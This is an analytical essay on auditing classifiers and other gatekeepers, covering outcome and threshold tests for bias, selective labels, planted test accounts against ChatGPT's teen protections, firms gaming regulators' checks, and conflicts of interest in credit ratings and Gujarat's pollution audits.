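Operators often know what share of the cases they act on turn out to be true, and an auditor could compare that share across groups. The economist Gary Becker proposed this comparison, called the outcome test, for lending. If borrowers from a minority repay their loans more often than other borrowers, the lender has probably held them to a stricter standard. Similarly, if an operator's bans of large advertisers are correct more often than its bans of small ones, it has probably required more evidence against the large ones.

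The test can give the wrong answer. In the example below, the scores are calibrated and missing a fraud is four times as bad as wrongly banning an advertiser, so the best threshold is 0.20 for everyone. The operator bans small advertisers at scores of 0.30 and above, but large ones only at 0.60 and above.

| Score | Small advertisers | Large advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1,500, banned | 10, banned |
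| 0.60 | 500, banned | 90, banned |
| 0.30 | 500, banned | 100, let through |
| 0.10 | 2,000, let through | 600, let through |
| Share of bans that were correct | 72% | 63% |
| Share of frauds just below the line | 10% | 30% |

The operator favours large advertisers, but its bans of small ones are correct more often, so the outcome test would wrongly suggest that it is harsher on large ones. Most of the small advertisers it bans are blatant frauds with scores of 0.90, which raise the average but do not help locate the line. The auditor can detect the favouritism by sampling advertisers just below the line for each size. If it investigated 100 of each, it would expect to find about 10 frauds among the small advertisers and 30 among the large ones. Chance alone would produce such a large gap in fewer than one in a thousand audits.

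*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example involving police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance treat both groups alike, but 75% of their searches of white drivers succeed, compared with 50% for black drivers. The outcome test, which compares these success rates, would wrongly find bias against black drivers.

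Simoiu and colleagues' alternative, the threshold test, estimates the threshold itself. For each racial group in each police department, it has three unknowns, which are the average risk, how widely risk varies and the officers' threshold. The records provide only two figures, the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that succeed. To estimate three unknowns from two figures, they assumed that risk in each department depends on one set of factors for race and another for the department, so data from one department help estimate the unknowns in others.

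The threshold test, applied to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, estimated that officers searched white drivers when the chance of finding contraband reached 15%, but black drivers at 7% and Hispanic drivers at 6%. In Raleigh, searches of black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% compared with 13%), so the outcome test, which compares these success rates, found no bias against black drivers. The threshold test still estimated a lower threshold for black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%).

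Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, objected that such estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the risks. They proposed combining the outcome test with a comparison of how often the decision-maker acts against each group. They proved that if one group's share of the cases rises or falls steadily with risk, at least one of the two comparisons must be right, so the conclusion is sound when both agree. The advertisers in the table meet the condition on shares, but the two comparisons disagree. The operator bans 56% of the small advertisers and 13% of the large ones, which correctly suggests favouritism, while the success rate of its bans points the other way. The combined test therefore gives no verdict.

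These methods also depend on how the records define success. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which adapted Gaebler and Goel's method to study peer review, cautions that a paper's later success is only a proxy for its quality. A suspicious activity report is also a proxy, because it records a suspicion, not a proven crime. If an operator's own staff decide what counts as fraud, they can lower the marginal hit rate by labeling doubtful accounts in the sample as legitimate.

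Researchers who study policing need statistical models because nobody can go back and search the drivers whom officers let go. An operator usually still has the accounts it let through, so an auditor with access to them can investigate a sample and needs far fewer assumptions.

### Cases that nobody has investigated

Without such a sample, the operator's records contain almost no information about its misses. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases ever get a true answer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody finds out whether a defendant kept in jail would have returned for trial. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where patients are more likely to get the definitive test for a disease if doctors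 already suspect they have it.

The service described earlier has 1,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to minors. At the lenient threshold of 0.50, it acts on 50 accounts and finds 44 minors. If it checks nobody else's age, those are the only minors in its records, so the classifier appears to have caught every minor even though it missed 56.

Sampling accounts just below the threshold would show that it was too lenient, because 40% of the accounts with a score of 0.40 belong to minors. But only 20 of the 56 missed minors have that score, so the auditor must also sample accounts with lower scores to estimate the total. The 600 accounts with a score of 0.01 need a larger sample than the rest. If the auditor checked only 25 of them, finding a single minor would add 24 to the estimate, when the group contains only six.

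Cases that never receive a score need a separate check. U.S. Bank's tests covered several of its rules, so they could not have revealed the transfers by non-customers that bypassed SearchSpace. They also missed alerts blocked by another setting, which kept the rules from producing a new alert for an account for 90 days after it triggered one, however suspicious its activity. According to FinCEN, a 2013 review of three rules concluded that the setting had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

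*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions under which researchers can estimate a single figure from incomplete records. Among cases that look alike in the records, chance must determine which ones get a true answer, and every kind of case must have some chance of getting one. A fixed threshold breaks the second condition because cases below it have no chance of getting a true answer, but randomly sampling those cases satisfies both conditions.

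If some people refuse to take part, the auditor may be able to give only a range. Suppose it asks 100 users just below the line to prove their age. Ten turn out to be minors, 70 prove that they are adults and 20 refuse. The share of minors could be anything from 10% to 30%, depending on how many of the 20 are minors. An operator that had declared a threshold of 0.10 might be almost exactly on target or far too lenient. Making the check easier and more private would narrow the range more than asking another 100 people in the same way.

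### Planted accounts

An outsider can work around missing labels by planting test accounts whose true status it already knows. It doesn't need the operator's cooperation to do this, and it can test both the classifier and everything that happens after scoring. Common Sense Media's institute for AI and young people used planted accounts in 2026 to test ChatGPT's protections for teenagers.

For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then used them as young teenagers might. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, both during and after school hours. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and some of its replies mentioned that age.

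Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reported OpenAI's reply that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of simply accepting a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, it gives users some extra protection, though less than in the teen version. The test ended halfway through those two weeks, so some of the accounts might have switched later. It still shows that a 13-year-old could spend at least a week in the adult version. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, argued on behalf of the testers that this is too long and OpenAI should identify teens faster or require stronger age checks first.

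The delay also seems inconsistent with OpenAI's promise to default to the under-18 version when in doubt. After a user has spent a week repeatedly claiming to be 13, it is hard to see what would justify confidence that they are an adult. The interim protections partly address this. The effective threshold for new accounts still looks more lenient than the stated rule, though the test cannot show whether revenue influenced it.

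Another weakness of the test is that the testers were adults pretending to be teenagers. ChatGPT's classifier uses patterns of behaviour as well as the subjects people discuss. Adults following a script may still type, pause and return to the service like adults, so the classifier may have had some grounds for treating them as adults. A fairer test would use the accounts of real teenagers whose families had agreed to take part.

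The institute also tested the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents when a teenager seems to be in danger. Testers opened more than a dozen teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced an alert. Weeks of other tests produced four alerts, one of which arrived three days after the first serious disclosure. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a conversation.

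When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it later added this to its help page. The institute found that it had linked some accounts for less time and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusion. Only the accounts linked for longer can show that the alert system failed. Even a few missed alerts on those accounts would be strong evidence if the alerts were meant to be reliable. A working system that caught 90% of such conversations would miss three independent ones in a row only once in a thousand times. The other accounts revealed a different problem, a waiting period that parents had no way of knowing about.

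The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that it takes money from philanthropists and industry, including some companies whose products it tests. It says it has complete editorial independence.

### Why the test needs adults as well

A bad classifier can do well on a test that plants only minors. A service that treated every user as a minor would catch every planted minor and get a perfect result. An operator could also improve its result by making the threshold stricter, without improving its software.

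Suppose a service misses 12% of minors and wrongly restricts 10% of adults, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. Changing the threshold so that the service misses only 5% of minors would make it restrict about 21% of adults. Among 100 minors and 900 adults, it would catch seven more minors and restrict about 97 more adults, or roughly 14 adults for each minor. Someone who considered a missed minor nine times as bad as a wrongly restricted adult would think the change made things worse, but a test that included only minors would show just the drop in missed minors.

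The planted adults should include people whom a classifier could easily mistake for teenagers, such as 19-year-old students, teachers preparing lessons and parents helping with homework. Such adults give OpenAI some reason not to rely on a single statement about age. A novelist, for example, might write "I am 13" while drafting dialogue. The auditor also needs a representative group to measure how often the service restricts ordinary adults, because the difficult cases alone would exaggerate the rate.

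The Youth AI Safety Institute did test for unnecessary action in another part of its assessment. Before it tested how ChatGPT handled mental-health crises, three psychiatrists decided that 201 of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. On a 13-year-old's account, the teen version gave no resource in 26% of those cases, but it also gave one for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder that did not need it. The institute warned that teenagers who keep seeing unnecessary referrals may stop reading them. The same approach would work for age checks, with adults planted by the auditor in place of the prompts that needed no resource.

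### How many accounts are enough

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a service misses 12% of minors, as OpenAI's age classifier reportedly once did, or 5%, one of the limits in Meta's settlement with the states. The auditor creates test accounts for minors and objects if the service misses at least a set number of them.

| Planted minors | Auditor objects at | Chance of objecting if the miss rate is 5% | Chance of objecting if it is 12% |
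|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 misses | 8% | 44% |
| 80 | 8 misses | 5% | 76% |
| 200 | 16 misses | 4% | 97% |

Twenty accounts are too few, because the auditor would fail to object to the worse service more than half the time. About 80 are enough for a reasonable test, and 200 for a good one. By the same standard, the auditor would need about 60 planted adults to tell whether a service restricts 10% of adults or 21%.

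A much smaller test can still detect an extreme failure. If the institute had used only three adult-registered accounts and their results were independent, a service that missed fewer than 37% of such accounts within a week would have missed all three less than 5% of the time. The result is hard to reconcile with a miss rate of 12% after seven days, unless the testers' behaviour made the accounts look adult. It is much weaker evidence about the miss rate after two weeks.

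These figures assume that the accounts are independent. If ten testers each ran eight accounts from the same office, one tester's typing habits or internet connection could affect all eight of that tester's results. With a correlation of 0.3 between each tester's accounts, the 80 accounts would provide about as much information as 26 independent ones. All the institute's accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, so results elsewhere might differ. An auditor should spread its accounts across many people and places, and run them for longer than the operator says it needs to make a decision.

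### When the operator recognises the test

An operator that knows how its examiners work can improve its test results more than it improves its service. Reuters' *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes how Meta did this with its Ad Library, a public database of the adverts on its platforms. Japanese regulators were searching the library to see how well Meta dealt with scams, and Meta feared Japan would soon require it to verify every advertiser.

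According to internal documents, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam adverts. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted adverts that looked fraudulent from both the ad library and Meta's platforms. The aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months they found fewer than 100 such adverts in a week, and none in the last four days of that week. A Japanese legislator publicly praised the decline, and the government did not introduce the rule that Meta feared.

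Meta then adopted the method in other countries and built a keyword list for each, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library so that searches showed only active adverts by default, which removed past frauds from the results. Whenever an advert appeared in a new search, Meta's systems checked it again for violations. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that removing scam adverts was not misleading. He argued that fewer scam adverts in the library means fewer on the platform.

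The deletions protected some users, as Stone says, but the documents describe an effort to remove the scams that regulators were likely to see. Suppose a country has 10,000 scam adverts and the regulator's usual searches would find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the number of scams falls by 5%, while the number the regulator finds falls to zero. Stone's argument would hold if Meta removed scams at the same rate everywhere.

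A regulator can detect this by keeping some search terms secret. Suppose its staff examine 200 adverts from their usual searches and find no scams, then examine 200 from new searches and find ten. If scams were equally common in both groups, all ten would turn up in the second group by chance only about once in a thousand times. The gap is even more suspicious because regulators chose the usual terms to find scams. The new terms become less useful once the operator sees them in its search logs, so the regulator has to replace them regularly.

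Better still, the regulator could draw a random sample from all the adverts that people saw, instead of using keyword searches. The operator could supply the full list of adverts and commit to it cryptographically before learning which ones the regulator would choose. To check that the list was complete, the regulator could recruit volunteers to record the adverts they see, and then look for those adverts on the list. The volunteers need not be perfectly representative, since even a few missing adverts would call for an explanation.

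An operator could also game an audit that samples accounts below the threshold. If it knew that the auditor always checked accounts scoring between 0.45 and 0.50, it could adjust its classifier to score doubtful accounts at 0.30, so that the auditor would find no missed cases in that band. Sampling the whole range below the threshold would expose the change. The operator might also recognise planted accounts by their creation date, location or internet address and treat them more strictly. To prevent this, the auditor can open the accounts months in advance, have ordinary people run them and wait until after the test to reveal which ones were planted.

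None of these precautions would have helped much at U.S. Bank, where staff could end the tests. The chief compliance officer also removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. In its own action, the Federal Reserve (2018) ordered the parent company to set up procedures for giving examiners adequate and complete answers. A regulator could go further by making below-threshold tests compulsory, choosing the sample itself and requiring the operator to explain any high hit rate within a fixed time.

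The operator should also have to keep a copy of every advert it deletes and record when and why it was deleted. An investigator could then see whether deletions surged just before each inspection, or followed the regulator's searches from one keyword to the next.

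## Do checkers bend towards whoever pays them? Evidence from credit ratings and pollution audits

An auditor can take all these precautions and still write a lenient report, because the operator usually pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. Audits of classifiers are too new to show how often this happens. But credit rating agencies have charged the borrowers they rate for about fifty years, and researchers have measured how this affected the ratings. A pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat also let researchers change who chose and paid the auditors of more than 200 factories.

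### How borrowers came to pay for ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D. A company that borrows by issuing bonds pays less interest if its rating is better. Regulators rely on ratings too. Some pension funds are allowed to hold only bonds rated BBB or better, a range called investment grade, and an insurer needs less capital to back a highly rated bond than a low-rated one.

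Credit rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but subscribers could easily pass them on. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that agencies began charging bond issuers in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying spread. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, and investors then got the ratings free. By 2008, S&P was charging companies up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500, so the fee on a $500 million bond could reach $212,500.

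Investors want accurate credit ratings, but issuers now pay for the ratings and want high ones. An operator that hires its own auditor is in the same position as an issuer.

### S&P before and after it charged issuers

Between 1970 and 1974, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings while S&P still charged investors. S&P began charging issuers in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the change, then rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds would have raised both agencies' ratings, so it cannot explain why S&P's caught up.

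In an online summary of their study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average increase in ratings at about a fifth of a category, equivalent to S&P raising one bond in five by a full category. This cut the interest rate by roughly 0.10 percentage points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If it had adopted a more generous scale for all bonds, the others should have gained too.

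Part of the increase may have a more innocent explanation. Becker and Milbourn point out that agencies take an issuer's private information into account only if the issuer pays, so S&P may have learned good news that it could not have known before. Agencies that switched to charging issuers also became better at predicting default, relative to agencies that investors still paid, so the switch may have made ratings both more generous and better informed. Similarly, an operator might show more to an auditor it has chosen than to one it has not.

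### Ratings more generous than the model

The packaged debt that failed in the 2008 financial crisis gave rating agencies more room for judgement. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools loans or bonds and sells claims on their income in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can deserve a AAA rating even if the underlying loans do not. The bank that assembles the CDO wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible, because investors accept a lower return on it.

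Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs using data from one of the leading agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's own model would rate AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA. The figures below come from a draft of the article, Griffin and Tang (2009), which covers CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007.

The agency enlarged the AAA share in 84% of cases, and its adjustments added 12.1 percentage points on average. The adjustments were largest for CDOs that did badly in the model. In the fifth of deals with the smallest AAA shares, the model supported 42.6% and the agency added another 26.8 points, which would be $134 million of extra AAA debt on a $500 million deal. In the fifth with the largest shares, the agency added almost nothing.

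An adjustment can be reasonable if an analyst knows something that the model leaves out. But Griffin and Tang found that the manager's experience, insurance and other protections did not account for the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades by July 2009. If the analysts had been adding useful information, large upward adjustments should not have predicted downgrades.

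The agency also applied its published standard leniently. Of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007, only 1.4% met its stated limit on the chance of default for that rating, and most met only the limit for AA. Investors who read the AAA standard would have misunderstood the one the agency applied, much like parents who know a service's declared threshold but not what happens to flagged accounts.

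This comparison does not isolate the effect of fees, because issuers paid for all the ratings. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) comes closer by comparing two departments of the same agency with different financial incentives. The department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored existing CDOs, and the deals that benefited most were more likely to be downgraded later. Sharing the agency's reputation was not enough to make the two departments equally strict. An audit firm therefore has reason to keep the staff who test a classifier separate from those who sell the firm's services.

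### More agencies, but higher ratings

Many regulators hoped that more competition would improve credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, a third agency that expanded at different speeds in different industries. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. They measured Fitch's market share from 1.1 million bond ratings, then examined how ratings by Moody's and S&P changed as that share grew.

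Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the older agencies rated companies 0.19 steps higher on average, equivalent to raising about one company in five by one step. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and allowed for changes in their finances, the effect shrank to about one company in nine. Ratings also predicted default less well where Fitch's share was larger. In one version of the test, where Fitch had a small share, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies. Where Fitch had a large share, they were 2.2 times as likely.

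Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that a good reputation is worth less when competition reduces future profits. Suppose an inflated rating earns an agency $1 million now and carries a 10% chance of a scandal that would wipe out its future profits. An honest rating is more profitable if those future profits are worth more than $10 million. If a competitor reduces them from $12 million to $8 million, the agency does better by inflating the rating.

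Fitch did not grow at random, so something else about the industries where it grew might have raised the ratings. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's share and the demand for credit, and they got similar results when they used Fitch's 1995 share of each industry to predict its later share. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) tested the relationship between Fitch's share and ratings again, with its own controls for this problem. The Fitch finding is less secure than the one about S&P's switch, where a second agency rated the same bonds.

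Competition between rating agencies may be more harmful when an agency needs the issuer's cooperation. Moody's and S&P rate almost every taxable corporate bond in the US even if the issuer refuses to pay, so an issuer cannot escape a bad rating by going elsewhere. The issuer of a CDO, however, can withhold the information an agency needs to rate it. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that agencies raised CDO ratings above their own models' results when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, so a second rating paid for by the issuer did not guarantee safety. An outside auditor also needs the operator's cooperation to see a classifier's scores.

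*Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating* (Xia, 2014) found that S&P's ratings improved after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began covering the same companies. The study covered 588 companies and about 12,000 observations from 1999 to 2011, according to a CFA Institute digest (2014). S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to a standard estimate of default risk after Egan-Jones arrived. Share prices also fell more when S&P announced a downgrade, which suggests that investors found its downgrades more informative.

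Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have picked those whose finances were about to attract attention anyway. But S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones gave a lower rating, which fits with S&P fearing that it would look too generous. The equivalent for classifiers would be a tester paid by parents or child-safety groups, whose results could embarrass the operator's own auditor.

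### Does reputation keep agencies honest?

Agencies reply that their ratings are worthless if investors stop believing them. In June 2007 S&P told an equity analyst that "reputation is more important than revenues". The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that charging issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or having the government sponsor ratings. It found that even among the mortgage securities and CDOs at the centre of the financial crisis, debt with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

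That finding concerns the order of the ratings, which can be right even if every rating is too high. Suppose three bonds with default risks of 1%, 4% and 10% deserve ratings of A, BBB and BB, but an agency gives them AA, A and BBB. The riskiest bond still has the lowest rating, but a fund that may buy only investment-grade debt can now buy all three. An age classifier can likewise be good at ranking users by how likely they are to be minors while its operator uses a lenient threshold.

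The studies do not support the stronger claim that reputation prevents inflated ratings, since agencies cared about their reputations throughout the periods that Jiang and colleagues and Griffin and Tang examined. *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, by Baghai and Becker, reports that S&P eased its standards compared with other agencies after a procedural mistake cost it much of its business in rating commercial mortgage securities. Issuers then began to hire it more often again. S&P may have needed to repair its reputation with investors, but issuers decided whether to hire it.

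Reputation probably prevents the worst abuses, and outside pressure can help. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of governments' credit ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that closer regulation weakened rating agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to gain market share.

### When investors want high ratings too

Making investors pay does not remove the conflict if they also benefit from a generous rating. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that issuer-paid S&P was stricter and more accurate than investor-paid Egan-Jones, while Fitch, also issuer-paid, was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Neither payment model gave consistently better ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which clients might want to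 hold without needing more capital. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that in at least three cases Egan-Jones's founder and main analyst learned whether a client was betting on or against a bond.

US life insurers are the most important current example. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) reports that their holdings of debt with private ratings, which the rating agency does not publish, grew tenfold to $478 billion in 2025. The insurer pays for the rating as the investor, but it also needs less capital when the rating is high.

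In 2021, regulators replaced six broad capital categories with 20 narrow ones, which made high ratings more valuable. Under the old rules, a bond rated A− needed no more capital than one rated AAA. Insurers that stood to lose most from the change increased their use of private ratings more than others did. If insurers had mainly wanted privacy, the two groups should have increased their use by similar amounts.

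Drexler and Polacek compared about 86,000 securities that insurers bought between 2020 and 2025, roughly 10,000 of them with private ratings. Privately rated bonds defaulted more often than publicly rated bonds with the same rating. The difference was equivalent to one notch, the smallest step on the rating scale, overall and three notches among investment-grade bonds. Privately rated bonds also paid 1.26 percentage points more interest, but this is partly because they are harder to sell, so the interest gap alone would exaggerate how inflated their ratings are.

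Researchers at Columbia Business School reached a similar conclusion, according to Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). KBRA, an agency that issues private ratings, disputed it. KBRA replied that, even on the researchers' assumptions, the whole insurance industry would need only about $4 billion more capital, as quoted in Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*. That is less than 1% of insurers' privately rated holdings, which KBRA's response, *Private Credit* (2026), puts at $481 billion. Such a small shortfall would suggest that insurers are not in danger, but the ratings could still be too generous.

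The earlier evidence was weaker. According to CeFPro Connect, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners found in 2024 that many private ratings were too high, then withdrew its report because of limited data. Fitch used the withdrawn figures to argue that insurers should choose Fitch over smaller agencies, and KBRA answered that Fitch was trying to break into the market. Both agencies had a financial interest in the dispute.

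### The Gujarat experiment

It may take years to learn whether a bond will default, but anyone with the right equipment can quickly repeat a pollution reading. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, used this to test a different way of hiring auditors. Since 1996 Gujarat had required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (nearly $500) on average, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

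The experiment covered 473 factories near Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one. They assigned auditors to the selected factories at random, and each auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool. Technicians from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.

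In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000, so the incentive did not raise the total cost.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that almost 85% of pollution levels were within the legal limit, but repeat readings put the share at about 56%. The difference of 29 percentage points was false passes, which the reform reduced by 23 points, or about 80%. The table shows the share of readings for soot and other particles that fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

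| System | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

An auditor who invents a reading has reason to put it just below the limit, where the factory passes without looking suspiciously clean. The reform made such readings much less common but did not eliminate them.

Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 that took part in the second year. The same firm reported higher pollution at factories under the reformed system than at factories that had hired it themselves. Its honesty therefore depended on the terms of the job, and the result can't be explained by honest auditors being keener to join the new system.

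About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed group's factories. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. Gujarat's regulator punishes readings far above the limit most severely, so these factories had the most to lose from a truthful report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten factories in the study. Better auditing might reduce pollution much less where a regulator rarely acts on bad reports.

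The whole package worked in the experiment, but the results don't show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced every part except accuracy pay at the same time. Accuracy pay came later, and Duflo and colleagues offer some evidence, outside the random comparison, that it improved reporting further. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the effect, because auditors in the new system received about 21,000 rupees more per audit, while doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more.

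Each part of the reform also seems to depend on the others. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. If factories chose their auditors, an auditor might accept occasionally failing a check of its readings in return for a reputation for leniency. A regulator that adopted only random assignment could not count on an 80% fall in false passes.

### The proposal for a public board to assign raters

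The US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a similar reform of credit ratings in May 2010. The amendment, from the Democrat Al Franken and the Republican Roger Wicker, covered CDOs and other packaged debt. A board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have chosen the agency that gave each deal its first rating. The issuer would have paid the fee, as before, but could no longer have rewarded a lenient agency with its next deal. It could still have bought further ratings from agencies of its choice.

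Congress dropped the proposal during negotiations between the Senate and the House of Representatives. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea and to create an assignment system if it judged one to be in the public interest. In its December 2012 report, the SEC described the arguments but did not endorse a system. It suggested a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC has not created a board since.

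Opponents feared that investors would treat an assigned rating as if the government had approved it. They also argued that agencies guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that a board might give complicated deals to agencies without the skill to rate them. A board could reward accurate agencies with more work, but it might wait years to learn which ratings were accurate. In Gujarat, repeat readings showed within weeks whether an audit was accurate. The senators' plan allowed random assignment but had no comparable way to recheck a rating.

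### What carries over to classifiers

A classifier's errors are more like pollution readings than bond defaults, because a second team can test the same service within days. Suppose an operator's auditor plants 200 minors' accounts and reports that the service missed 10 of them, or 5%. A second team plants another 200 and finds 24 misses, or 12%. If the service had not changed, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The operator's change log would show whether an update could explain the gap.

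Having a second team repeat the auditor's tests is more necessary for classifiers than for bonds. Defaults are public, so investors eventually find out which ratings were wrong even without a second check. When a classifier treats a minor as an adult, there is usually no such record. An auditor can therefore keep a good reputation for years while passing classifiers that should fail, unless somebody pays to repeat its tests.

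Repeat tests deter false reports only if the penalty is large enough. If a false pass helps an auditor keep a contract worth $100,000 in profit, and a second team checks one audit in five, being caught must cost the auditor more than $500,000. A ban on all auditing might cost that much, but losing one year's fee would not.

Results that cluster just below a limit are weaker evidence of lying in classifier audits than they were in Gujarat's pollution audits. A factory cannot control its pollution exactly, but a classifier's operator can adjust the threshold until it misses 4.9% of minors under a limit of 5%. Honest audits of many such operators would report figures close to 5%. Only repeat tests can distinguish these honest results from invented ones.

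Paying auditors for accuracy works best where testers agree on the truth. A date of birth settles whether a user is a minor, but two honest teams can disagree about whether a post is hateful. If an auditor earns a bonus for matching the second team's results, it has a reason to copy that team's judgement instead of using its own. A regulator could avoid this by giving both teams the same labelled examples, though whoever labels them would have considerable influence over the result.

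Random assignment is also harder with few clients. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms, while only six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord. A firm that a public board assigned to OpenAI might hope to sell it other services later, or to avoid seeming harsh to the other five. The board would need to restrict such sales for some years. It could pay auditors from a common pool, but it might struggle to find firms that understand the systems and do no business with any of the six.

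### Checkers who gain from false alarms

Some checkers have the opposite incentive. Suppose a supplier charges $1 for each identity check on the service with 1,000 accounts. At the strict threshold of 0.10, the service sends 200 people for checks, 116 of whom are adults. If the threshold rises to 0.50, it sends 50 people, including six adults. The supplier's income falls from $200 to $50, and $110 of the lost $150 came from checking adults who should not have needed it.

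A supplier that sells both age estimates and identity checks can profit from poor estimates. Under the 2% limit on missed minors discussed earlier, Idemia's second prototype would send about 85 of every 1,000 adults for a further check, and Neurotechnology's first would send 308. A firm that sold the less accurate software and charged for each check would earn more than three times as much from those checks. The operator has good reason to buy from another supplier because it pays for the checks and loses customers, but a regulator that relies on the firm's advice lacks that protection.

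A flat fee may not solve the problem. If the supplier receives $200 however many checks it performs, and each check costs it 50 cents, it keeps $100 at the strict threshold and $175 at the lenient one, so it gains from missing minors. The operator could remove both incentives by paying a fixed fee plus the exact cost of each check.

Regulators have no sales to protect, but they attract more blame for missed minors than for wrongly stopped adults. Suppose that a missed minor does nine times as much harm as a wrongly stopped adult, but a regulator receives only a tenth of the blame it deserves for the adults. Its best threshold is then 0.1/9.1, or about 0.01, instead of 0.10. As with an excessive fine on an operator, the service would catch 10 more minors but wrongly stop 190 more adults. Publishing both error rates would make wrongly stopped adults harder to ignore.

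Auditors may be lenient to keep clients who could hire someone else, but a regulator funded by industry does not face the same pressure. Britain's Ofcom, for example, recovers the cost of its online safety work from the companies it regulates, but the fees are compulsory and the companies cannot switch to another regulator. Officials who hope to work in the industry later have a more personal reason to be lenient.

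Testing bodies vary more. NIST, a government institute, publishes results for weak prototypes as well as strong ones. The Youth AI Safety Institute receives industry funding but still published a harsh report on ChatGPT's teen version. A donor might still influence which products it examines, and a body that depends on publicity may benefit from an alarming result.

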